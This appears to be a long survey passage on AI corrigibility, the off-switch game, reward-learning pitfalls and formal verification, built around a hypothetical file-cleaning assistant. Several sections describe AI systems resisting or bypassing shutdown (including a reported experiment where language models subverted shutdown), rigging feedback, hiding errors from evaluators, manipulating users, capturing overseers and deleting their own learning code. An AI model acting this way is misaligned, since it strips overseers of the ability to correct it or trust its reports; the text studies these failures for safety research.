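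Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should obey every order for a trial period and use those orders to test its model. For each order, it estimates the reward from that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward that makes the order most probable, should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. After ten orders to leave a folder alone, the file-cleaning assistant would have disagreed with all of them, so it would obey the eleventh. With a ten-order trial, the simulated robots did better when their models were missing features and no worse when no features were missing.

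### Errors the system can't detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose a system records two different actions as the same action and always performs the worse one. It will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial, then keep choosing the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the system will never shut down.

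Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. A system can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows it. In 10% of systems, the programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the faulty system calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky route whatever the human advises. When θ is 1, the faulty system loses 50. This happens in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which the other games can't offset because none yields more than 2.

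Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. The file-cleaning assistant would also ignore the button if its designers had entered a "records" operator's value for deletion as 4 instead of −4. Deletion would then be worth at least 2 under both candidates, so the assistant would treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

If programmers force the system to shut down on command, the average payoff in Carey's game rises to 0.9. But a faulty system will bypass the button if it can. Heavily rewarding systems for shutting down makes even those without faults shut down. Another approach, utility indifference, gives a system that shuts down the reward it would have expected from continuing. Carey shows that a simple version fails if avoiding the button brings any benefit, however small, such as spare parts the system can use elsewhere.

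A defender of the off-switch result can reply that the theorem doesn't cover systems with wrong models, and that designers can include their own possible errors among the candidates. If the file-cleaning assistant starts with even odds on the two operators and allows a 10% chance that the 4 should be −4, deleting at once is worth 2.6 and waiting for a rational operator is worth 2.8, so the assistant waits. Carey answers that designers would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. He would rather the system have a small, verified module that can shut it down even when the rest is wrong, and no incentive to remove that module. He thought this was feasible but left the design to others.

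### When the system has nothing left to learn

A system that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The basic game leaves out the system's option to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows what they want, and then act on that knowledge.

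Suppose the file-cleaning assistant could disable its switch and read the operator's emails until it knew which kind of operator it had. With p = 0.9, this plan is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Waiting for an operator who errs 20% of the time is worth 1.36, and waiting for one who never errs is worth 1.8, the same as the first plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. The essay adds that a system that expects to learn enough later already has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

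Designers can't keep the system open to correction by making people's wishes impossible to infer from their behaviour, because pressing the off switch is also behaviour. If pressing it reveals nothing about those wishes, the system has no reason to comply. Leaving some uncertainty that no evidence could settle doesn't help either, because the system would then act as if it had a fixed objective.

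The most direct reply is that a system which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs a switch. The essay accepts this, but it is about a system that learns everything it can from a flawed starting point and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It could ask about colours forever without finding out that people don't want the paperclips. Similarly, the assistant in the legal hold example keeps archiving, no matter how many folders it sees the operator leave alone.

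Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give another reason for deference. Even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may lack a fact that the human has, such as a call from the company's lawyers that morning. This reason applies as long as the system expects the operator to know things it can't easily find out, so it is strongest for systems that know less than their operators. The essay suggests that a system should ideally believe its own reasoning about its goal may be flawed in a way that more evidence won't fix. It compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the fatal one. The essay offers the puzzle as a starting point for research, not as a design.

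### Doubts about the signal

The off-switch theorem also makes assumptions about how the system reasons. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines them using an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected utility of 40.5. If Rob hears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

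Neth also questions whether a system would always value the information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because it might mislead. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also refuse it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a system that knows it might update wrongly can have reason to refuse evidence.

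Designers could respond by building systems that maximise ordinary expected utility. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their assistants to be too. A switch that cuts the power would remove the danger of a misheard answer, but the assistant could still have a reason to disable the switch beforehand. These objections show that deference can fail, but not how often. Deference is fragile in the hotel example because only 0.5 is at stake, while the file-cleaning assistant at p = 0.9 tolerates an error rate of 18%.

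In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human can see everything that matters. They show that the best joint plan may then have the system bypass even a perfectly rational human. For example, suppose deleting a folder is worth −10 if somebody needs it and no copy exists, and 2 otherwise. The operator knows whether somebody needs the folder, and the assistant knows whether a copy exists. There is a 50% chance that somebody needs it and, independently, a 50% chance that a copy exists.

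If the assistant always waits, the operator stops the deletion of every needed folder, because deleting one is worth −4 on average. The assistant and operator together then earn 1 per folder. They would earn 1.5 if the assistant deleted copied folders without waiting and proposed deletion only when there was no copy. Waiting would also earn 1.5 if the assistant could tell the operator about the copy. But Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited channel for messages can make the system defer less.

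### Giving shutdown priority

Some researchers would change the kind of preferences the system has. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if people have limited rationality, a system will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their utility. A network that makes a single prediction doesn't represent this uncertainty.

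A system could also let people decline to rank two options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) suggests that people may find options incomparable because their rationality is limited or because they have several utility functions in mind. If forced to choose between such options, they may choose differently on different days. A system that expects a complete ranking will interpret this inconsistency as error, and the break-even rates show that it will defer less to a person who seems more error-prone. Allowing for incomparable options prevents this misinterpretation, but it doesn't protect the off switch from a system that has good reason to think its operator is wrong.

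Benavoli and colleagues approach the shutdown problem from a result by Elliott Thornley: a system that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. A system discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. They propose making the value of shutting down depend on what the operator says, and ranking obedience to that instruction above everything else. If evading shutdown instead carried a penalty of 10, an assistant that gained 2 per deleted folder would evade shutdown to delete six folders. Under a strict ranking, it would not evade shutdown to delete any number of folders.

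They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues as evidence that current methods don't produce such a ranking. Language models working through a series of tasks received a warning that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which should take precedence over user messages.

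Under a strict ranking, the assistant would never archive a folder if doing so added even a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash that blocked the switch. Designers would therefore have to decide how small a risk to ignore, and they would also have to define evasion. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of preference is hard to learn from data, so people would probably have to write the priority by hand.

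### Steering a robot by example

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a different kind of correction, in which a person steers a robot towards any goal through their own actions. In their game, which has no off switch, a human and a robot are building a shape from blocks and have two left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

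A conventional robot assumes that the human acts as they would alone. The human putting a block at the side is only weak evidence for the first shape, because somebody building the second might do the same. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, this move can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the new probability is less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top. If the human starts with the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way, the human can't prevent them from building the second shape.

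Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the human anticipates this mistake. A human who wants the second shape would place a block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side signals the first shape. For a nearly perfect human, the robot becomes certain after one action, whatever its starting probability. This answers the worry about bad priors in games where every goal has its own signal, the human loses nothing by sending it, and the true goal is on the list. The demonstration used computed behaviour and no human participants. A person who wanted the second shape but didn't know the convention could still put a block at the side and mislead the robot.

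### Shaping the evidence

A system can also avoid correction by influencing the evidence. Suppose the file-cleaning assistant starts at even odds and follows a crude rule in which "yes" means the operator is a "space" operator and "no" means a "records" operator. It can delete, archive or leave the folder, as before. If it asks a neutral question, its expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If it asks "Shall I free up some room?", both kinds of operator say yes, so under the rule it expects a value of 2 from deleting. The assistant therefore asks the leading question and deletes the folder, which is actually worth −1 on average.

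*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the system can steer it towards objectives that are easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. The paper proves that an uninfluenceable process can't be rigged. An assistant whose model of people predicts that everyone says yes to the leading question would learn nothing from the answer. It could then do no better than archive for 1, so it would prefer the neutral question. This supports Russell's argument that a machine gains nothing by corrupting its feedback, but only if the model of people correctly predicts how the machine's behaviour affects what they say.

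Even if the model is right, the incentive can remain when the system is able to change what people want. Daily warnings about a full disk might turn a "records" operator into a "space" operator. If designers score each deletion by the operator's wishes at the time, the assistant then gets 2 per folder instead of 1. By the operator's earlier wishes, each deletion is worth −4. If designers always used the earlier wishes, the assistant would ignore an operator who changed their mind for a good reason, such as the end of a legal retention period.

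*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight ways of deciding which wishes should count. Each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. An off switch won't necessarily help, because a person whose wishes have changed may see no reason to press it.

Systems trained on human judgements can also raise their scores by controlling what evaluators see. Suppose an assistant tries to archive ten folders, but two transfers fail. An evaluator who sees the error messages gives it 8 out of 10, while one who sees a log without them gives it 10. Training for high scores therefore favours hiding the messages. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system spends too much effort making its good work visible. They show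 that designers who model what evaluators can't see can sometimes recover the true objective from the feedback, but in other realistic cases the feedback doesn't contain enough information.

Later experiments produced such behaviour in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved appropriately with the others. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to real people, but it shows that measuring only average behaviour can miss the problem.

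Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a system with the correct goal of human welfare could gain by managing the people who hold the veto. If five overseers act for 1,000 people, harm to those five has little effect on total welfare. Under assumptions that mostly favour deterrence, the system would still gain by capturing the overseers if this recovered more than 0.5% of the goal's value. The argument applies to a system that considers its goal settled and sees no value in correction. Clark accepts that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, the incentive reverses for a system that is uncertain about its goal.

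### Removing the learning mechanism

A system that can modify itself can avoid correction more directly. Soares returns to the Hibbard example and imagines a system that currently gives its highest ratings to puppets imitating happy people. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to make fewer puppets. Deleting the part of itself that learns from the data would therefore score well by its current ratings. Programmers could try to protect that code, but Soares doubts they could trust the protection once the system understood itself well enough to modify its own code. He wants systems to give low ratings to the removal itself, but in 2015 nobody had a complete proposal for this.

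Whether the file-cleaning assistant has this incentive depends on how it evaluates the future. If it treats "space" as certain, it values deleting at 2 and archiving at 1, so it would expect to lose 1 per folder by learning something that made it archive instead. If it gives "space" a probability of 0.9, deleting now is worth 1.4, while learning the truth first is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. It then has a reason to keep its learning mechanism as long as it thinks it might learn something that would change its actions. Armstrong pictures a value learner as a series of agents, each using new information to determine the values of the next. Soares's problem arises when one agent judges its successor by its own current values.

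A system with no incentive to avoid correction could still lose the ability to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a system that simplifies its internal concepts to perform better on a narrow measure. It might discard distinctions needed to represent consent or harm because they never affected its score. The system would treat later corrections that depend on those distinctions as noise or isolated exceptions. For example, an assistant that no longer distinguished records a court may ask for from other old files could obey an order to leave one folder alone without learning to leave other folders of such records alone.

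## What code has to be trusted and what can be proved

Carey's idea of a small, verified shutdown module follows a common strategy in computer security. Engineers keep the part that people must trust small enough to check, and the rest can be as complicated as necessary. The trusted base of a safety claim is all the code, data and assumptions that must be right for the claim to hold. An error outside the trusted base may make a system slow or useless, but it can't make the claim false.

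### How a proof shrinks the trusted base

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-known example. A kernel controls which programs may use a computer's memory and devices. Russell and colleagues cite seL4 as a complete kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification, which strongly guarantees against crashes and unsafe operations. The proof would have failed if a mistake in the code had broken the specification, so users don't have to trust the code itself. They still have to trust the specification, the program that checked the proof, and the assumption that the processor behaves as the proof supposes.

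Tegmark and Omohundro note in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that verifying seL4 took people an enormous effort because proofs are hard to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Checking a proof is much easier, since a program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, is 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in standard set theory in time proportional to the proof's length.

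Those 300 lines run on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, which must also be trusted unless somebody has verified them. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), the researcher davidad argues that this need not lead to an infinite regress, because people can verify a checker by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean. They would then have to trust Lean's own core, but many other proofs also depend on that core, so people have more chances to notice an error in it.

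A proof covers only what its specification describes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a range. Attackers could get around even these requirements through side channels. For example, a program that never prints a password may still reveal it by how long it takes to reject a wrong guess.

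### The argument for a small learning procedure

Advocates of preference inference can apply the same strategy to objectives. Designers write a short learning procedure, verify it and leave it fixed, and the procedure later learns the details of what people want from data. For the file-cleaning assistant, the code for the Boltzmann rule, Bayes' rule and the choice of action would fit on a page and would work equally well with two candidates or two thousand. A hard-coded objective needs a new rule for each new consideration, and any two rules can conflict, so the number of pairs to check grows from 190 with 20 rules to 19,900 with 200.

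Two documents from 2015 recommend both value learning and research on formal verification, but neither claims that learning values would leave less code to verify. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* calls for systems that can learn values while they run. Steinhardt's essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* recommends algorithms that learn values "rather than requiring them to be hand-coded". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) repeats the recommendation about learning values and credits it to Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who were then GiveWell's scientific advisers.

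Less code doesn't always mean a smaller trusted base, because the data belong to the base too. If a log records "archive" as "delete", a flawless program will learn the wrong objective from it. Such errors are a particular worry because, according to Steinhardt's essay, a system may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values, whereas it will probably notice a false belief about the world when its predictions fail. An assistant that overestimates the free space on a disk will get an error message when the disk fills up, but it won't get one for deleting a folder it wrongly thinks nobody needs. The survey adds that people may find learned values harder to inspect than written ones.

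The written part may also grow. Human behaviour is hard to specify because nobody designed it to have a short description. A realistic human model has to allow for slips, false beliefs, temptation and limited attention, and these interact much as hard-coded rules do. For example, somebody who rarely checks the screen is also less likely to notice a slip.

Still, the approach has an advantage when one procedure serves many people, because designers can verify the inference code once instead of checking a separate hand-written objective for each person. This reuse also makes an error in the human model more serious, since it affects everyone.

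### A theorem about unasked deletions

According to Russell and colleagues, a verification theorem for an agent has the form "If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ." The file-cleaning assistant provides a small example. Suppose it deletes a folder without asking only when p, the probability of "space", is above 0.98, the point at which a question stops being worth the interruption. The theorem is then:

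- φ: the prior and the human model are right, so half of all operators are of each kind and they choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1
- ψ: fewer than 2% of unasked deletions, averaged over all operators, are for "records" operators

To prove it, let h be everything the assistant has seen an operator do. If φ holds and the code applies Bayes' rule correctly, the share of "space" operators among all those with history h is p(h). The assistant deletes unasked only when p(h) is above 0.98, so fewer than 2% of the operators with any such history are "records" operators. The overall share of wrong deletions is

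Σ P(h) × (1 − p(h)) / Σ P(h)

where both sums run over the histories after which the assistant deletes unasked. This is an average of numbers that are all below 0.02, so it is below 0.02 as well.

For example, among 10,000 operators, about 3,326 "space" operators and 25 "records" operators delete their first folder by hand. The assistant's p is then 0.993 for all of them, so it deletes the next folder without being asked. About 0.7% of these deletions are wrong.

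This average is little comfort to a "records" operator, for whom every unasked deletion is wrong. That operator needs a limit on the chance of the assistant ever crossing the threshold, and designers can prove one. Each time a "records" operator deletes a folder by hand, which has a probability of 0.0049, the odds of "space" rise by a factor of 135.7. Any other choice multiplies the odds by 0.3364. The average factor is

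0.0049 × 135.7 + 0.9951 × 0.3364 ≈ 1

The average odds across "records" operators therefore stay at their starting value of 1, however many folders the assistant observes. A p of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 49. If the assistant stops updating for any operator whose odds reach 49, the average is still 1, so at most one "records" operator in 49, or about 2%, can reach those odds. In this example the actual share is about 0.5%.

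The limit for each "records" operator doesn't depend on the real mix of operators, but the average limit does. If 90% of operators were "records" operators and the assistant kept its 50/50 prior, 6.2% of the unasked deletions that follow a first deletion by hand would be wrong, more than the 2% allowed on average, though the risk to each "records" operator wouldn't change. Both limits require the human model to be right.

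### How slips and legal holds break the guarantee

Russell and colleagues distinguish two reasons a verified agent can still behave badly: the assumptions φ may be false, or the requirement ψ may allow behaviour nobody wants.

The theorem's assumptions are false if operators sometimes slip. If 10% of choices are random slips and the assistant's model doesn't include them, about 3,160 "space" operators and 189 "records" operators delete their first folder. The assistant still calculates a p of 0.993 for all of them and deletes the next folder without asking. Of these deletions, 5.6% are wrong, nearly three times the proven limit, even though every line of code meets its specification. Designers can restore the limit by adding slips to the model. One deletion then gives a p of only 0.944, so the assistant asks before deleting the next folder. The new theorem assumes that 10% of choices are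 slips and that they land on the three options at random.

The legal hold also shows that the requirement ψ is too weak. After the operator leaves three folders alone, p is 0.037 and the assistant archives the fourth. This satisfies ψ because the assistant has deleted nothing, but it alters files that a court has protected. Designers might add a second requirement, that archiving without asking never leaves the operator more than 1 worse off than the best action. This is easy to prove for the two candidate objectives, since a "space" operator loses 1 and a "records" operator loses nothing. But an operator under a legal hold loses 4. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the operator's objective is on the list of candidates, and a proof checker does not test whether the list is complete.

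### What designers can prove about each component

The table divides the assistant into six components.

| Component | What designers can prove | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and prior | The probabilities add up to 1, and every candidate gives every action a value | The operator's objective is on the list and its prior is not far too low |
| Human model | The code computes the stated choice probabilities | People choose this way, including when they slip or hold false beliefs |
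| Evidence channel | Every log entry has a valid form, and the program never alters old entries | The log shows what the operator did, and nobody steered or faked the choice |
| Inference code | Its output is the posterior, or within a stated distance of it | The compiler, processor and proof checker work |
| Decision rule | The assistant never deletes unasked when p is 0.98 or lower | The threshold reflects the real cost of questions and mistakes |
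| World model | A plan meets the requirement inside the model | The model matches the real disk, so that archived files stay readable, for example |

Russell and colleagues recommend dividing an agent into components like these so that designers can combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole. Designers also need to prove that the parts fit together. Suppose the inference code outputs the probability of "records", but the decision rule treats that number as the probability of "space". Each component meets its specification, but after the operator archives four folders, the number reaches 0.987 and the assistant deletes the fifth. An attempt to prove the whole assistant correct would fail and reveal the mismatch.

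### Proofs about learning and probabilistic code

Formal methods suit the inference code best because mathematics determines exactly what that code should compute. Designers still have to prove that the program matches the mathematics. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* warns of bugs that stay hidden during ordinary testing, such as accumulated numerical errors. Suppose the assistant stores each candidate's running product of choice probabilities in standard double-precision arithmetic. After an operator has left about 310 folders alone, the product for "space" is too small to store and becomes zero. After about 565, the product for "records" does too, and the program divides zero by zero. To rule out this error, a proof has to cover the arithmetic the computer performs, not just exact fractions. Designers can avoid the problem by storing logarithms instead.

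Designers of an inference program that samples can prove that its rule for moving between candidates preserves the right proportions. After one archived folder, the sampler moves from "space" to "records" in 0.252 × 1 of its steps and back again in 0.748 × 0.337 of them. Both products are about 0.252, so the proportions stay the same. The proof doesn't show that a particular run has lasted long enough to reach them.

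Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about what a program learns. Suppose there are N possible rules, one of which makes no errors, and the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases. A learner that picks any rule fitting all m examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, err in at most a fraction ε of future cases if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 rules and both ε and δ at 1%, the formula requires about 1,150 examples. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so it would need about 1.1 trillion examples. Sharper bounds exist for some cases, but Russell and colleagues judged in 2015 that such guarantees mostly covered unrealistic settings and required impractically many examples even there.

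Researchers can also prove properties of a network after training. Davidad points to VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks, as evidence that people can prove statements about every input in a range, whereas a test covers only some. For a reward model that scores deletions, a suitable property might be that freeing more space never lowers the score, all else being equal. To prove that the score reflects what the operator wants, researchers would first have to state that claim formally. Steinhardt observes in an essay that even for speech transcription, it is unclear what language could express the requirement that a system transcribe speech correctly.

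### Guaranteed safe AI

"Guaranteed safe AI" proposals combine a formal model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. The verifier accepts a plan or program only if it comes with a proof that, according to the model, it meets the specification. Davidad's Safeguarded AI plan is one example. Powerful AI systems search for a plan and a proof, and a verified checker with a small trusted core examines the proof. People check only the specification and the concepts it uses, which Davidad expects to be much simpler than the plan, just as scientific principles are simpler than engineering blueprints.

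Davidad would specify only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value. He thinks even this would take a great deal of work. Since nobody can prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a disaster, the proofs would give upper limits on the probability of one. He would also give a system no extra score for raising its probability of success above a level such as 98%, because it can nearly always raise that probability a little by gaining more power. The file-cleaning assistant would have a small version of this incentive if rewarded for certainty, since it could become more certain by reading the operator's private emails.

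Tegmark and Omohundro propose a related approach based on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People would write the specification with AI assistance. AI systems would write the code and the proof, and secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

A commenter on davidad's essay doubted that the checking is possible even in principle, because a realistic world model has too many states. Grouping similar states would help, but the result would depend on the quality of the grouping. Davidad accepted that more precise limits need more computation and that existing methods won't scale well, but he argued that the limits can still be valid. If they are too loose to justify a plan, nobody uses the plan, so the project fails without causing harm. He thinks the hard part is developing a good framework for building world models.

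Simplifying a model can make it possible to check, but it can also limit what the model can guarantee. If each file in a folder of 4,000 can be present, archived or deleted, the folder has about 10¹⁹⁰⁸ possible states. A model that tracks only how many files are in each condition has about eight million states, which a computer can check. But this model doesn't distinguish a tax record from an old installer. To remain valid, it has to treat any deleted file as a possible tax record, so it can guarantee safety only for plans that delete nothing.

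### A verified boundary around an untrusted model

*Containment Verification* (2026) removes the AI model from the trusted base. It puts a boundary between the model and the outside world and proves, in the verification language Dafny, that no action the model could request leads to a forbidden state. The proof uses induction to show that the starting state is safe and that every possible request from a safe state leads to another safe state. A second proof connects this simplified description of the system to a more concrete description of how it operates.

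The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, its training, its prompts or how it selects actions. People still have to trust the boundary's policy, the definitions that link the two descriptions, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes requests to the boundary. They must also assume that every real effect goes through the boundary. For example, the boundary could block the file-cleaning assistant from deleting any file that has no backup, but the guarantee would fail if the assistant could start a maintenance script that deletes files directly.

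This protects the operator even if the assistant has inferred a completely wrong objective, but only from harms that somebody has written down. The backup rule, for example, won't stop the assistant from archiving a folder under legal hold. An assistant that does nothing also satisfies the rule, so the operator still needs inference to get useful work done. Hand-written limits cover a few severe harms, and learned preferences guide everything else.

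### Bounds based on the worst plausible candidate

Bayesian safety bounds use inference to set the safety limit itself. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, and colleagues proposed bounding the probability of harm using the worst hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence. The mathematics resembles the argument about "records" operators. If the true candidate is on the list and the human model is right, the chance that its posterior ever falls to δ times its prior is at most δ. A system that keeps every candidate above that level will therefore keep the true one throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. The system refuses any action that would be harmful under a candidate it has kept.

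Suppose the assistant sets δ at 1% and counts an action as harmful if the operator would value it below leaving the folder alone. With only "space" and "records" on the list, the assistant keeps "records" until the posterior for "records" falls below 0.005. After one deletion by hand, that posterior is 0.0073, so the assistant still won't delete unasked. After a second, it is about 0.00005, and the assistant can delete unasked.

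The rule also handles the legal hold if "hold" is on the list. "Hold" has a prior of 1% and remains until its posterior falls below 0.0001, so at first the assistant won't archive unasked. If the operator archives two folders, the posterior of "hold" falls to about 0.00001 and the assistant can start archiving. If the operator leaves folders alone instead, "hold" becomes more probable and the assistant never archives. An assistant that maximised expected value with the same three candidates would have archived a folder at the start.

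This caution can keep the assistant from acting usefully. For each useful action, a long list will probably contain some candidate under which that action is unacceptable, and the assistant has to wait for evidence against all such candidates. Some can never be ruled out. No observation counts against the perverse operator, for example, so if designers include perverse versions of both kinds of operator, the assistant can never archive or delete a folder. Designers have to exclude such candidates by assumption.

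The bound also requires exact posteriors. Nobody can compute these for a model with billions of weights, or find the worst plausible hypothesis. A network trained to approximate the answer could miss that hypothesis, and the theorem would not cover the error.

### When short code runs a large network

The page of inference code could contain one line that calls a language model to estimate how likely the operator's choice was under each candidate. The code would still be short, but its length would be a poor measure of how much people have to trust, because billions of learned numbers would determine the estimate.

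If the network only searches for candidates, plans or proofs, a short trusted program can score or check what it finds. But a candidate such as "Keep anything a court might ask for" can't be scored until something interprets it. If a network does the interpreting, designers have no independent answer to compare it with, so the network is part of the code that has to be trusted.

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this by using neural networks to discover knowledge and then converting that knowledge into ordinary code that a machine can verify. They expect that the powerful verified systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they acknowledge is controversial. Their early targets include computer security, privacy and critical infrastructure, where people can write much clearer specifications than they can for human wishes. It is uncertain whether anyone could convert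 what a network has learned about what a court might want into code that people can check.

Leike and colleagues reply more modestly that if judging results is easier than producing them, a reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the system trained with it. People would still have to trust a network, though it would be a simpler one.

### Specifications that nobody can verify

Russell and colleagues note that in software verification, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that reward models, preference data and written principles only move the alignment problem into the specification, which may fail to capture what people intend. Leike and colleagues suggest that researchers could one day prove that a system meets a learned specification, but add that the proof would be only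 as useful as the specification is accurate.

One response is to verify a larger system. If designers prove the 2% theorem for the whole assistant, nobody has to trust the separate specification of the inference code, because any error in it that mattered would have made the larger proof fail. People then have fewer specifications to read, but they still have to judge the outermost one. Davidad would have people audit that specification directly, and would use their reactions to simulated consequences only to find safety properties they forgot to write down. He argues that the system has less incentive to fool these people because it isn't trained to please them.

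When a system infers preferences, its outermost specification has to state how people's choices depend on what they want. Designers can test the parts of that statement that make predictions, such as that "records" operators delete about 0.5% of folders. Other parts, such as the assumption that people aren't perverse, don't affect the predictions, so people have to accept or reject them on other grounds.

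Verification itself also has limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites the result that no procedure can decide every interesting property of every program. Even for systems with finitely many states, checking rules about the order of events, such as "Delete a file only after its backup has succeeded", can take impractically long in the worst case. The paper acknowledges that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, a student could verify the file-cleaning assistant's decision rule, because it compares one number with a threshold.

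That remains true only while the rule stays fixed. An assistant that can rewrite its own code could remove its learning mechanism or replace the verified rule, so a guarantee would have to cover every later version. Russell and colleagues point out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system like itself. In 2015 they didn't know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle. Designers of a file-cleaning assistant can avoid the problem by denying the assistant write access to its own code, but then the access controls become part of the trusted base.

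## Testing a learned objective before relying on it

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that its learned objective matches the operator's. People have to test the objective, which they can do by questioning the system, estimating how much its plans might lose, comparing its reward function with another, or watching what it does.

### A driving test for machines

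Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted something like a driving test, with a few questions that a person could put to any system to learn whether it will act as they wish. They call a system with policy π ε-aligned if, in every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the highest value achievable from that state under the human's reward function, and V^π(s) is the value the system achieves. If ε is zero, the system's behaviour is optimal.

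Suppose the file-cleaning assistant must keep or delete each of 1,000 folders. The operator wants a folder deleted if deleting it frees more gigabytes than there are percentage points of risk that somebody will need it. The two closest calls both carry a 10% risk. One frees 12 gigabytes and should be deleted, and the other frees 9 and should be kept. A tester has to ask only about these two. If the assistant gets both right, it must value space and treat each percentage point of risk as worth between 0.9 and 1.2 gigabytes. No other folder frees between 0.9 and 1.2 gigabytes per percentage point of risk, so the assistant will decide all 1,000 correctly.

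That conclusion assumes that the assistant's objective is a weighted sum of space and risk, and that the assistant always acts on it. If the objective also gave weight to a folder's age, the assistant could answer both questions correctly and still delete the wrong folder. The questions also don't test how the assistant handles legal holds, because neither space nor risk represents them.

Under these assumptions, Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient test exists for four kinds of access. The tester can read the system's weights, or can query its reward in particular states, the total reward it expects from particular states and actions, or its preference between two courses of events. For k features, k well-chosen reward queries are enough. The system must have strict preferences, because any behavior is optimal for a system that values everything equally.

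A tester who can only watch the system act can never certify it exactly, however many actions they observe. For example, a system that picks between two actions at random will pick the right one ten times in a row in about one of every 1,024 ten-action tests. In a small environment, a tester who could read the probability of every action could rule out chance as the explanation.

Brown and colleagues found that two preference questions were enough to certify any system that met the assumptions in a grid where the goal was worth 50, water −50 and every other square −1. Tests based on actions were less reliable and sometimes passed misaligned systems. They also tried a driving simulator in which the tester's reward function was unknown, so a program first had to infer it from the tester's preferences. With simulated testers, the best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them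 needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was only 72%, so a pass was weak grounds for relying on a system.

### How much a policy could lose

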